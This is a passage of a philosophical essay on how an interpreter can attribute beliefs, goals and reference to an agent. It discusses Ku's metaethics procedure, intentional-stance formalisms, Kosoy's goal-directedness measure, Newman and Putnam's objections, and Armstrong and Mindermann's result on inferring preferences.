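A woman climbs nine flights of stairs to her office every morning because she is afraid of the lift. She says that lifts are safe, and she lets her children ride in this one. An interpreter could attribute to her a high credence that the lift will fall, which explains why she climbs the stairs but not why she lets her children take the lift. A more charitable interpretation is that she expects to panic in the lift and would rather climb the stairs than panic. On that reading she is rational, and she values avoiding panic rather than avoiding lifts.

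We can check this reading with a causal model. If it is right, she would take the lift if someone blocked the panic, told her so, and changed nothing else. If she kept climbing, we might suspect that she believes the lift is dangerous. But if her credence in a crash also turned out to be negligible, the climbing would be a habit that serves none of her ends, and charity would have given us the wrong reading.

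Addiction is harder to interpret as rational. Suppose a man flushes his pills down the toilet every night and buys more every morning. If nothing changes overnight except the time, no fixed utility function that ignores the time makes both choices rational. An interpreter could say that his preferences switch twice a day. Ku's two levels also allow the description that he values the pills every morning but has a higher-order standard by which he should value them less. On this description, he fails to revise his values as his standard prescribes, so the attribution scores badly for higher-order rationality.

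An interpreter who gave charity enough weight could avoid attributing a failure to the man by not attributing the standard he fails to meet. He would then have no objection to his craving, and the flushing would be a nightly change of taste. The more weight charity has, the stronger the case for this reading. But the standard seems to influence what he does. If it also makes him avoid certain friends and sign up for a clinic, then an attribution that leaves it out explains less of what his brain does.

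If the interpreter keeps the standard, the later stage of Ku's procedure can discount the craving as a distortion, which Ku defines as a change in value that doesn't come from satisfying one's higher-order criteria. A commenter on *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* objected that "One person's bias may be another person's taste", and that people's distortions are much of what makes them unique. Ku answered that distortions are judged by the person's own standards, since few if any norms apply to every agent. Ku added that two people with the same standard can still differ if that standard takes their present state into account.

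This answers the worry about imposing one ideal on everybody. But it assumes that the interpreter has already found the right standards, and for the man with the pills, which standards are right depends on the weight given to charity.

### Why rationality is cheap

Charity may make an interpreter treat people as more rational than they are. It is also very easy to satisfy, as McGregor and colleagues prove for systems that the interpreter knows only from the outside.

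They describe a system's policy as a transducer. A transducer gives a probability for each possible action. After it acts and receives an input, it becomes another transducer, which does the same for the next step.

To interpret the system, McGregor and colleagues connect it to a second transducer, which takes in the system's actions and returns its inputs. This transducer represents the world the system supposedly believes it is in, which need not resemble the real one. At every step, the imagined world also produces a signal of success or failure that the system cannot see. They call this world, together with its signal, a teleo-environment. A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy has a higher probability of succeeding at least once. If the system's policy is optimal, the interpreter may attribute those beliefs and that goal to the system.

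They prove that a policy is deterministic if and only if it is the *only* optimal policy for some teleo-environment. We can build such a teleo-environment for the foraging creature. Suppose it believes that food turns up at either site by the toss of a fair coin, and that a hidden judge is watching. As long as the creature has always followed the register rule, each visit has a 50% chance of winning a prize. After a single departure from the rule, it can never win.

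A creature that follows the rule for ever is certain to win eventually. One that first departs from it on visit *t* can win only on the visits before that, so its chance is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t-1}$$

which is always less than 1. Since every sequence of finds can occur in this imagined world, the register rule is the only policy that is certain to win. On this reading, the creature's behaviour is perfectly rational, and it has no interest in food.

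The same construction works for a turnstile, or for any other system whose actions depend only on its past inputs. It fails for a system that chooses at random. If tossing a coin between two actions is optimal, then always taking either one is just as good, so the random policy isn't the only optimal one. But every system, including a random one, is optimal for a world in which success is impossible.

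Older, similar-sounding theorems in decision theory start from an agent's preferences. They show that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if maximising expected utility, with credences and utilities that are fixed except for fairly simple changes, such as a new zero or unit of utility. McGregor and colleagues start from behaviour instead, and find that attributions of very different kinds can fit the same system.

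This is also a problem for Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices. The triangle that moved around a grid could fail to count as an agent only because they limited it to four goals. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, question whether behaviour can separate agents from other systems even in principle.

The beliefs in these attributions also change unexpectedly. Suppose that a system's first action succeeds 90% of the time. After a success it is in world X, where only action A would bring another success, and after a failure it is in world Y, where only action B brings success. It can't sense which world it is in. An observer would put its chance of being in X at 90%. Yet the system should choose B, because if it is in X it has already succeeded once and gains nothing from a second success.

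The system therefore behaves as if it were certain that it had failed. Under the general rule, which McGregor and colleagues call value-laden filtering, the attributed beliefs update by Bayes' theorem as if the system had also learned that it has not yet succeeded, whether or not that is true. They prove that if an attribution is permissible now, updating it this way gives a permissible attribution at the next step. One can also convert any attribution into another that gives every policy the same chance of success, but in which beliefs update in the ordinary way and only the first success counts. The system's behaviour fits both the description that it is sure it is in Y and the description that it thinks X far more likely but cares only about a first success.

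The framework counts a system as rational within its limits if its policy does at least as well as every other policy in some restricted class. Suppose a driver has to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always exits, he leaves too early, and if he never exits, he misses both. His best plan is to decide by tossing a coin at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time. McGregor and colleagues use a similar problem to show that the best policy for a system without memory can be random, and that value-laden filtering can then fail.

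They suspect that bounded rationality will help to show which attributions are worth making, but it could just as easily make the problem worse. McGregor and colleagues' definition allows a restricted class to be any set of policies, so any policy is the best in a class that contains only itself. Limits are informative only if we have some independent reason to impose them. Ku's interpreter has such a reason, because the causal model shows that the creature's register has only five possible values.

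McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can identify which attributions are consistent with a system's behaviour, but not which are better or more natural. They doubt that it would often be useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by attributing to it the belief that it must do exactly what it does. The framework also cannot distinguish believing that a jar holds seven biscuits from believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. A person can easily hold one belief without the other, but both describe the same state of the world.

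Lewis and Grandy could reject the belief in a hidden judge at once, because nothing in the creature's experience supports it and we would not form it in the creature's place. Ku's requirements cannot exclude this belief so directly, because the creature's credences about the judge are coherent and its actions serve its goal. Compression does count against attributing the belief. The creature's supposed beliefs have to include the register rule, so the description contains the whole rule plus the claims about prizes.

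### Scoring a goal against chance

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, has proposed a measure that builds this objection into the attribution of goals. The measure is part of a plan for an AI that would work out its user's values and act on them. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes the plan, once called PreDCA, under its newer name, Physicalist Superimitation. The plan is based on a theory that treats an agent as part of the physical world. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* argues that without such a theory, an agent's hypotheses need an extra rule to connect physics with what the agent observes, and that this rule is likely to be more complex than the laws of physics.

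Kosoy's idea is that an agent probably has a goal if a random policy would rarely serve that goal as well as the agent does. For a program *G* and a utility function *U*, the measure in bits is

$$g(G\mid U)=-\log_2\Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\big[\,U(\lceil G\rceil,\pi)\ \ge\ U(\lceil G\rceil,G^{*})\,\big]$$

Here *G*\* is the policy that the program actually follows, and *π* is a policy drawn at random from a distribution *ξ*. *U*(⌈*G*⌉, *π*) is the expected utility if the program followed *π* instead. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as the agent, the measure is 10 bits. Kosoy then discounts complicated goals, giving each one a probability in proportion to

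$$2^{\,g(G\mid U)-K(U)}$$

where *K*(*U*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the utility function.

Without the discount, contrived goals would score highly. There are 32 ways to assign a site to each of the creature's five register values. Only two get as much food as the creature does: its own assignment and the one that differs only by going right in the tie at 0. So the goal of getting food scores log₂(32/2) = 4 bits. The goal of following exactly the creature's assignment scores 5, since only one of the 32 achieves it. But listing that assignment also takes 5 bits, so the discount reduces this goal's score to zero.

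Whether this works in general depends on how we draw the random policies. Suppose the register has 1,001 levels and every assignment is equally likely. Following the creature's assignment then scores 1,001 bits. The rule `n>=0` is four characters long, or 32 bits, so this contrived goal still scores about 969 bits after the discount and beats any description of food longer than 31 bits. If we instead draw policies by writing programs at random, simple policies are more common. The chance of drawing the rule is then roughly 1 in 2³², and the contrived goal again scores about zero after the discount.

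With random programs, no goal can score much above the length of the agent's own policy, because a random program always has some chance of being that policy. A goal therefore gets a clearly positive score only if it is shorter to describe than the behaviour it explains. Winning at chess is such a goal, since the rules are much shorter to describe than a policy that plays well. The foraging creature's whole policy is only four characters long, so hardly any goal could be shorter, and the goal of getting food does not get a clearly positive score.

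The hidden judge points to another way round the discount. The creature's goal in that story is simply to win a prize, which is short, and the complicated part is in its beliefs. If we calculate expected utility from one fixed set of credences for all agents, nobody can use this trick, but then an agent can't have mistaken beliefs of its own. If we may choose the beliefs freely, the judge returns with a high score. Another of Kosoy's definitions therefore also penalises beliefs *ζ* for their distance from a standard starting point *ζ*₀, measured as

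$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\zeta_0\,\Vert\,\zeta)$$

This penalty may be too small. Suppose the creature gives the judge a credence of 127/128 and distributes the remaining 1/128 according to *ζ*₀. Its distance from *ζ*₀ is then at most log₂ 128, or 7 bits, however complicated the judge's rule is. Unless the definition excludes such mixtures, an interpreter can still hide a long policy in an agent's beliefs with only a small penalty. Kosoy's measure therefore blocks contrived goals, given the right choice of random policies, but it blocks contrived pairs of goal and belief only if the penalty on beliefs roughly matches the length of the rule they contain.

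*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) defines a measure of goal-directedness for causal models, the kind of description Ku starts from. It adapts a method for inferring rewards from behaviour and can score a system against a single known utility function or a whole class of them. If we choose the class in advance, we can leave out goals that merely restate what the system does, but we also miss any real goal we did not think to include.

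## What the attributed beliefs and values are about

Suppose the procedure selects the reading on which the foraging creature has credences. A register at 1 then works like a credence of 0.8 in some proposition X, and some outcome Y has a utility of 1. We can't tell from the ten transitions that X is "the left site is rich" or that Y is food. A gambler choosing between two slot machines, one paying out on 80% of plays and the other on 20%, could have the same table of states. For the gambler, X would be about a slot machine and Y would be money.

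Ku needs to know what X and Y are because a brain's utility function is first stated in the brain's own expressions. Before comparing one person's utilities with another's, Ku replaces those expressions with the things in the world they refer to. This requires a metasemantic theory, which explains how thoughts and words come to be about particular things. In *Against Metasemantics-First Moral Epistemology*, Hambly and Yeo warn against using such theories to argue from what moral words are about to conclusions about what is right. Ku claims only to show how to identify a person's standards, and stays officially neutral on what those standards are.

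### From sense data to the rich site

Ku's second stage starts with sense data, the states that a brain's senses put it in. According to *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, each sense datum refers to its own occurrence, and all other content consists of logical and causal combinations of sense data. Ku treats this self-reference as primitive, meaning that nothing more basic explains it.

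Suppose the creature has a sensor that flashes when it finds food, and that being at the left site feels different to it than being at the right one. The flash means only that this flash is occurring, and the left feeling means only that this feeling is occurring. Logic can combine them into "a flash with the left feeling, or no flash with the right feeling", which is the evidence that adds 1 to the register. Adding causal structure makes it possible to describe something outside the creature. "The left site is rich" becomes roughly "something lasting makes flashes come on 80% of visits with the left feeling and 20% of visits with the right one". The creature's concept refers to whatever fits this description, which is the food supply at the two sites.

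Ku would probably not attribute beliefs about outside things to the foraging creature. Ku thinks the simplest systems with beliefs refer only to their own sensory states, and that reference to outside things "is earned" by the way a system reasons. A brain can be credited with content such as "the cause of this and that sensory state" only if that content explains its workings and behaviour better than "this sensory state" does. Ku's example of a system that meets this condition is a brain that reasons according to the axioms of Pearl's causal models.

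We can test the creature by setting off its sensor with an electrode that also makes a buzz. A creature that treated flashes as signs of food would learn to ignore a flash with a buzz, because such a flash is equally likely whichever site is rich and so should leave the odds unchanged. But the foraging creature still adds 1 to its register if it is on the left. On Ku's theory, then, its credence of 0.8 is about where flashes come from most often, and its utility of 1 is for flashes, so the electrode would satisfy it completely.

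Ku uses compression to answer a possible objection that even the creature that ignores the buzz only has beliefs about patterns of flashes and buzzes. Suppose food affects *k* yes-or-no sensations, such as a smell and a taste, which are independent of one another once we know whether food is present. A brain that stored a probability for every combination of sensations would need 2<sup>*k*</sup> − 1 numbers, while one that represented a single hidden cause would need only 2*k* + 1. With three sensations both need seven numbers, but with ten the first needs 1,023 and the second needs 21. If we find a brain that stores the 21 numbers and uses them as the second brain would, the description with a hidden cause is the better account of how it works.

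### Intensions

Descriptivists hold that a word or concept refers to whatever fits the description a person associates with it. On a causal theory of reference, it refers to whatever has the right causal connection to it, even if the person's beliefs about that thing are mostly false. Saul Kripke gave the best-known argument for the causal side in *Naming and Necessity*. Many people know only one thing about Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. If a man named Schmidt had found the proof and Gödel had stolen it, simple descriptivism would imply that these people refer to Schmidt when they say "Gödel". Kripke thought it obvious that they would still be referring to Gödel.

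Ku calls the theory neo-descriptivist. On this view a concept has an intension, which is roughly a function from possible worlds to what the concept refers to in each. For the rich site, the intension is

$$I(w)=\begin{cases}\text{the left site} & \text{if left has food on 80\% of visits in } w\\ \text{the right site} & \text{if right has food on 80\% of visits in } w\end{cases}$$

A creature can have this concept without knowing which site is rich. If its credence that the left site is rich is 0.8, it assigns a total probability of 0.8 to the worlds in which *I*(*w*) is the left site.

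Ku illustrates the difference between intension and reference with the phrases "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney". They may refer to the same animals, but they differ in meaning. In a possible world where some animal has a heart but cleans its blood without kidneys, only the first phrase applies to it. Ku argues that an intension, unlike a reference, does not depend on the outside world, so we can use it to explain behaviour by processes inside the brain. If we explained a man's movements by what his thoughts refer to, a distant object would seem to move him without affecting his brain.

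A neo-descriptivist can handle the Gödel case by including the causal connection in the description, as in "the man this name has come down to me from". Ku's "the cause of this and that sensory state" is such a description. This approach requires attributing thoughts about causes to people who may never have had them consciously. Ku can accept this, since the test is how a brain reasons, not what its owner would report.

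Intensions can't distinguish the belief that there are seven biscuits from the belief that the square of their number is 49, and neither can McGregor and colleagues' framework. But Ku builds contents out of parts, so the two beliefs could differ in how their contents are put together.

### The thermostat

In 2021 a commenter objected to Ku that desires are about the real world, so their role can't be entirely inside the head. The commenter's example was a thermostat in which a metal spring bends with the temperature and opens or closes a switch. Suppose the switch closes below 20 °C. If it turns on a heater, the thermostat keeps the room near 20 °C, and we might say that it wants to warm the room when the room is cold. If the same switch turns on an air conditioner, a cold room gets colder. The commenter would not assign the thermostat any goal in the outside world without knowing what the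 switch controls.

Ku replied that a system this simple refers only to its own sensory states, and that different outside causes are not what lets more complex systems refer to external things. This means the thermostat's goal could only be about the spring, but it does not determine whether the thermostat wants the spring bent or straight. A bend closes the switch, and no part of the device represents what happens next. The commenter therefore seems right about thermostats, though Ku could reasonably deny that they want anything.

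Ku's reply works better for a brain that represents the effects of its actions. Suppose a man turns a dial because he expects warm air, but the dial is connected to the air conditioner. He still wants warmth and has a false belief about the dial. We can find both the desire and the belief in his brain without knowing how the dial is connected.

Two creatures with identical brains in different surroundings are a harder test. Unlike the original forager, both represent the causes of their flashes. The first lives where the left site is rich, and the second where the right site is rich. But an experimenter has reversed the second creature's sensor, outside the brain, so that it flashes only when a site is empty. Both creatures therefore get flashes on 80% of visits to the left. Given the same sequence of flashes, their brains go through the same states and both keep going left, where the first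 eats on 80% of its visits and the second on 20%.

On a simple causal theory, the second creature wants empty sites, because they set off its sensor. Ku would give both creatures the same intension, "the cause of the flash", which picks out food in the first creature's world and empty sites in the second's. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* requires replacing the brain's expressions with their referents for comparisons between people. After that replacement, the two utility functions differ, so the surroundings also affect Ku's final answer. Ku grants that reference depends on the world, and so disagrees with the commenter only about intensions.

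A richer description of food would avoid the odd conclusion that a starving creature wants empty sites. Suppose both creatures think of food as "what causes the flash and ends the hunger". In the second creature's world, empty sites cause the flash and food ends the hunger, so nothing fits the whole description. Its desire then refers either to nothing or to whatever fits best. If it refers to whatever fits best, we need a rule for weighing the flash against the hunger.

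The commenter also imagined a superintelligence that first meets a human who gets pleasure from a brain electrode, and concludes that humans value pleasant brain states. If it had met our distant ancestors first, it might have concluded that humans value nutritious food or healthy babies, though the brains are much the same in both cases. On Ku's theory, "the cause of this pleasure" would refer to the electrode for the first human and to food for the ancestors, unless the brain's description of what it wants includes more than the pleasure.

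### Newman and Putnam

A description such as "the cause of the flash" identifies a thing by its place in a structure. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman showed how little we can learn about things from the structure they belong to. He was reviewing Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter*, whose central claim, according to Demopoulos and Friedman, is that our knowledge of the external world is purely structural.

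A theory might claim only that some relation holds from a first thing to a second and from the second to a third, and between no other pairs. In logic, any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation. The set containing only (stone, cloud) and (cloud, bucket) therefore makes the theory true of a stone, a cloud and a bucket. We can build such a set for any three things and any pattern of pairs among them, so this theory, like any other that specifies only a pattern, is true of any three things.

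*Is Structure Not Enough* quotes Newman's general theorem that we can always find relations among a collection's members "having any assigned structure compatible with the cardinal number" of the collection, which is its number of members. If we know only the structure of the world, the only thing left to discover by observation is how many things it contains.

*Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes this reading of Russell from a milder one, on which we know how things are related but not which things they are. That knowledge is far from trivial, but it does not help here because we want to know which things a belief is about.

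In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam made a similar argument about reference. We can swap what all of someone's words refer to and still leave every sentence true or false as before. Suppose a creature has names for the left site, the right site and a nearby stone, and a concept that applies to whichever site is rich:

| Expression | Ordinary referent | Permuted referent |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the left site | left site | stone |
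| Name for the right site | right site | left site |
| Name for the stone | stone | right site |
| "Rich", in worlds where left is rich | left site | stone |
| "Rich", in worlds where right is rich | right site | left site |

If the left site is rich, "left is rich" is true on the ordinary reading. It is also true on the permuted reading, where "left" refers to the stone and "rich" applies to the stone. If the right site is rich, the sentence is false on both readings. The creature's credences are equally coherent on either reading, and its brain goes through the same transitions. We therefore cannot use isomorphism, compression of the transition function or coherence to determine whether the creature is thinking about a feeding site or a stone.

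### Do sense data block the objection?

Sense data limit these tricks because their referents are fixed, so "the flash" refers to the flash on every interpretation. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) discusses theories in which terms for observable things keep their meaning and the theory claims only that some unobserved things play the remaining roles. Such a theory is true exactly when its original version has a model that gets the observations right and contains the right number of unobserved things. So if "causes" may stand for any relation, a creature that predicts flashes correctly can hardly be wrong about what causes them.

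Russell answered the objection in a similar way. In a letter to Newman of 24 April 1928, he wrote that he had always assumed a connection in space and time between what we perceive and the rest of the world. Philosophers usually read the letter as admitting that he had overstated his view. Landini argues in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* that the printed text is missing a "not", and that restoring it changes our understanding of how Russell saw the challenge.

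The combinations are causal as well as logical, which gives Ku a stronger defence than sense data does. If "causes" means real causation, the stone no longer qualifies, because the flashes would continue if someone carried it away but would stop if someone removed the food. Ku's interpreter can check this because it has a causal model of the world.

Putnam would answer that the same permutation applies to the creature's concept of causing. We could take the concept to stand for a relation that holds between the stone and the flash whenever real causation holds between the left site and the flash. This substitute has the same structure as causation, so it obeys all of Pearl's axioms. Reasoning in accordance with the axioms therefore doesn't show that a creature is thinking about causation. A parallel dispute about scientific theories suggests that adding a stronger vocabulary isn't enough.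 Melia and Saatsi tried to escape Newman's objection by adding phrases such as "it is physically necessary that". Yudell (2010), in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, argues that this works only if we also restrict which relations count, a step Melia and Saatsi had rejected.

Lewis defended such a restriction in the 1980s, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* and *Putnam's Paradox*. He held that some properties are more natural than others because they mark real similarities between things. Mass and charge are perfectly natural. The longer a property's definition in terms of perfectly natural ones, the less natural it is. More natural properties are more eligible as referents, so the best interpretation balances how well the referents fit what a person thinks against how eligible they are. The ordinary meaning of "rich" is preferred to the permuted one because the permuted one's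 definition has to mention both the ordinary property and the swap. Lewis meant this constraint to hold whatever anyone thinks. If it depended on people believing in naturalness, Putnam could permute that belief too.

Ku's procedure relies on a similar choice, because it takes the world's ontology as given. If the supplied model has a variable for food at the left site and none for the permuted property, the interpreter will choose food. But then whoever supplied the ontology has already excluded the permuted property, which is what Lewis's proposal was meant to do. If the model describes only particles, a feeding site is an enormously complicated arrangement of them, and the interpreter needs a rule for preferring it to the many other arrangements that fit.

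Requiring real causation among sensible variables still doesn't settle which cause a belief is about, because a flash has a whole chain of causes, including a nerve impulse, a seed in the mouth, the plant that dropped the seed and the rain that watered the plant. If the creature also thinks of the thing causing the flash as the cause of a certain smell, we can exclude the nerve impulse, since it doesn't produce the smell. We can exclude the rain by asking for the nearest common cause, since the rain affects both sensations only through the seed. We can't narrow the choice this way for a creature with a single sensor.

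A brain might also classify things in ways its interpreter has no words for. Cappelen and Dever, in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine an AI that searches a community's records to find out why people are dying younger. It identifies a factor present in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high air pressure. No human concept matches this factor, so translation would fail. Ku's method could still describe the factor without naming it, for example as "the common cause of these readings".

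Cappelen and Dever's other example is harder for Ku to handle. A map-making AI that keeps improving its methods might end up with maps that mix distance, time and politics and no longer represent anything by naming objects and describing them. Ku allows only logical and causal combinations of sense data, so if any brain represents things another way, the second stage would either miss that content or give it the wrong form.

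## Rival attributions that fit equally well

Knowing what a creature's states are about doesn't tell us how strongly it believes something or what it wants. The foraging creature could be learning where the food is, changing its taste for the left site, or trying to satisfy a hidden judge. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that even if we know everything a person would do in every situation, any preferences are compatible with that behavior, and looking for the simplest explanation does not single out the right ones.

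### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a planner

Armstrong and Mindermann represent what someone wants by a reward function *R*, which gives every action in every situation a number from −1 to 1. A planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy, so all of a person's skill, forgetfulness and bias belongs to the planner. An attribution is then a pair (*p*, *R*), and it is compatible with the person's policy *π* if

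$$p(R)=\pi$$

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy.

We can treat the foraging creature's five register values as five situations, with two possible actions in each. If each of the ten combinations of situation and action has a reward of −1, 0 or 1, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 reward functions. One of them rewards the creature only for going right, and another gives a reward of 0 for every combination. Under the theorem, all 59,049 are compatible with the creature's behavior.

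Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities. The first is harmless, because changing the unit or the zero of a reward function doesn't change which option is best. The second arises when we have seen someone in too few environments. A man who always takes the only road to the market may like the market or the road, and we could build a second road to find out. The new ambiguity is worse because building more roads doesn't resolve it, since we can attribute whatever he does to his planner rather than to what he likes.

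A helper who wanted to serve the man would have no safe choice. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the helper does, some reward function makes it at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake. If the helper can't tell whether the man wants food or wants to avoid it, tossing a coin to decide whether to bring some will be wrong half the time on either assumption. Always bringing it will be wrong every time if he wants to avoid it.

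### Why simplicity does not help

A planner made to order for one policy looks contrived, so the obvious remedy is to prefer simple pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, and describe three degenerate pairs that do very well by this measure:

- The planner always produces the policy *π*, and every reward is zero. On this reading, the foraging creature wants nothing and acts out of habit.
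- The planner picks whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what *π* prescribes and 0 for anything else. The creature wants to do exactly what it does.
- The planner picks the action with the *lowest* immediate reward, and doing what *π* prescribes has a reward of −1. The creature wants to avoid whatever it does, and always fails.

To see why these pairs are simple, suppose we have the shortest program for any compatible pair, credible or not. A few extra lines can run its planner on its reward function, which gives the policy. A few more can wrap that policy up as a planner that ignores its input, and set every reward to zero. The first degenerate pair therefore needs at most a small number of bits, *c*, more than the shortest pair of all:

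$$K(p_\pi,0)\le K(p,R)+c$$

The same argument works for the other two. Every compatible pair contains enough information to produce the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the policy, and the degenerate pairs are only slightly longer than it.

There is also a fourth rival, which reverses a credible pair. If a planner *p* produces the right policy from *R*, then a planner that does the opposite of what its reward function calls for produces the same policy from −*R*. In the Python programs used earlier to measure compression, the creature's choice of site was

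`a=.2+.6*p>=.8-.6*p`

where `p` is its credence that the left site is rich. It goes left if food is at least as likely there. We can also write

`a=.8-.6*p<=.2+.6*p`

and read it as a creature that wants to find sites empty, and goes left if the left site is no more likely to be empty than the right one. Both lines have 18 characters, so a preference for short programs cannot tell us whether the creature wants food or wants to avoid it.

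These results assume a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which the few extra lines are short. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that a language designed to favour the credible pair would reverse the ranking, and that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. The assumption seems fair, because negation, a loop over actions and a function that ignores its input are short in every common language. Designing a language that favours the credible pair would also require already knowing what the person wants.

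Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a credible pair is *more* complex than the degenerate ones. A credible pair has to specify exactly how biased a person is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full attribution would need a figure for each person and each product. The policy does not supply these figures, because they depend on what we count as a mistake, and people disagree about that. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagreed about which answers to a well-known puzzle about gambles were rational. Philosophers have also looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without success.

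Judges disagree, which shows that there are many credible pairs, but one of them could still be short. Much of the result holds even if the conjecture is false, because a credible pair that was the shortest of all would be at most *c* bits shorter than the degenerate ones, and a different choice of language could reverse that difference.

Penalising slow programs doesn't help either, because we can write a planner that recognises a reward function of this form and runs the policy just once, instead of once for every action it considers. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone or of the reward function alone doesn't work, because each limit admits at least one degenerate pair. Requiring both to be equally complex also fails, because we could use one degenerate pair in half of the situations and another in the rest.

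### Which rivals Ku's criteria exclude

Armstrong and Mindermann don't discuss Ku's criteria, but we can apply them to each rival. To make the comparison fair, we assume that every reading of the creature includes the right rule for updating the register. The lengths below cover only the choice of site.

| The creature… | Isomorphism | Compression | Charity | Ambition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wants nothing and acts out of habit | passes | 48 bits | passes, since all options tie | fails if habits don't count as explanations |
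| wants to do exactly what it does | passes | 48 bits plus a short planner | passes | passes |
| wants to avoid whatever it does | passes | 48 bits plus a short planner | fails on every visit | passes |
| wants empty sites and picks the worse one | passes | 280 bits | fails unless *n* is 0 | passes |
| wants food and picks the better one | passes | 280 bits | passes | passes |

Unlike simplicity, charity rules out both readings on which the creature acts against its own wishes. With the register at 2, a creature that wanted empty sites would lose 0.765 − 0.235 = 0.53 units of utility on every visit. But charity would mislead us about anyone who really does act against their own wishes, such as a gambler who keeps going to the casino and hates every evening there.

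The habit reading is harder to exclude. On it, every outcome has a utility of zero, so all options tie and the tie-breaking rule determines everything the creature does. Ku could require a decision algorithm to break ties in one fixed way, such as always going left, and the habit reading would then predict the wrong behaviour. Otherwise we have to rely on ambition, counting only what the creature's credences and utilities explain.

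The attribution that the creature wants to do exactly what it does passes every test, but we have better grounds for rejecting it when the brain is more complicated. Suppose one part of a man's brain affects whether he stops at wells, what he pays for a flask and how fast he walks home. If we treat his whole brain as a single state and let the rewards depend on it, we can still say that he wants to do each of these things for its own sake, and this satisfies Ku's matching condition. But it leaves out the part of his brain that affects all three choices. In an ambitious attribution, that part would be his thirst.

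### Ambiguity in rational agents

The first theorem relies on the freedom to choose the planner, which is lost when the planner is fixed in advance. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. They worked out what remains ambiguous about the reward function even when we know the planner and have unlimited data.

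One planner they consider is noisily rational, so it picks better actions more often but sometimes picks worse ones. Even this planner's complete policy leaves two kinds of change to the reward function undetectable. The first, potential shaping, assigns a number Φ to each state and changes the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* by action *a* to

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

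where *γ* is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. Suppose a woman walks from her house to a bench and then to a well, with *γ* = 0.9. If Φ is 5 at the bench and 0 elsewhere, she gains an extra 4.5 for reaching the bench and loses 5 for leaving it. The loss comes one step later, so from her house it counts as 4.5 and cancels the gain. If she sits on the bench for ever, she loses 0.5 at every step, which also adds up to 4.5. She therefore behaves the same way whether or not she likes arriving at benches and dislikes leaving them.

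Potential shaping preserves the best policies in every environment, so we can't detect it by moving the well. Compression usually rules it out, because the extra rewards make the description longer without explaining any more behavior.

The other undetectable change concerns actions with uncertain results. Suppose a lever gives a man an apple half the time and a pear half the time, and his behaviour shows that a pull is worth 5 to him on average. The apple could be worth 10 and the pear nothing, or the apple 2 and the pear 8. This doesn't matter as long as the lever stays the same, but if someone adjusts it to give only apples, a pull could be worth any amount. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function learned in one environment can be essentially unconstrained in another where actions lead to different results. Ku's interpreter can avoid this problem because a causal model of the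 man's brain includes what he would do after learning about the adjustment.

Asking people to compare short stretches of behaviour reveals more. If they make mistakes more often when two options are close in value, the frequency of their mistakes shows how close the options are, and the comparisons determine the reward for every possible step. People who never made mistakes would reveal less, because their choices would show only which option is better. But the method depends on people making mistakes exactly as the model assumes, and Skalse and colleagues note that real people rarely fit such models.

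### Looking inside

A causal model can distinguish between attributions that fit the same behaviour equally well. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that loses only if he holds one particular pair of cards. Bob has been playing very confidently, and she calls his bet. Two goals that are exact opposites in this hand could each explain her call. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and have inferred from his confidence that he will.

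If Alice were a program, we could look at the code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* one half. The two versions clearly have different goals, provided that the variable labelled as her chance of winning really is that, but the parts of a brain don't come with labels.

Inner workings can differ in many ways even when the task is tiny. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) raises the question of whether explanations of how artificial neural networks work are identifiable, meaning that only one explanation fits. In one small step, the foraging creature works out whether a visit is evidence for the left site, based on whether it went left and whether it found food. Suppose it does this with two switches that each respond to these two facts by some rule, and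 a third part that reads only the switches. Each switch has 16 possible rules, so there are 16 × 16 = 256 ways to set up the pair. In 84 of them, the switches carry enough information for the third part to give the right answer every time.

All 84 mechanisms are consistent with the creature's behaviour, and a causal model shows which one it uses. Rival mechanisms are therefore not the main difficulty for Ku, as long as we restrict the translations that could make one mechanism look like another. But some rival attributions remain even when we agree about the mechanism.

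### Ties that survive a complete causal model

So far, we have read the register as odds of 4ⁿ to 1 that the left site is rich. We could also read it as odds of *b*ⁿ to 1, for any *b* above 1:

$$P(\text{left is rich})=\frac{b^{n}}{1+b^{n}}$$

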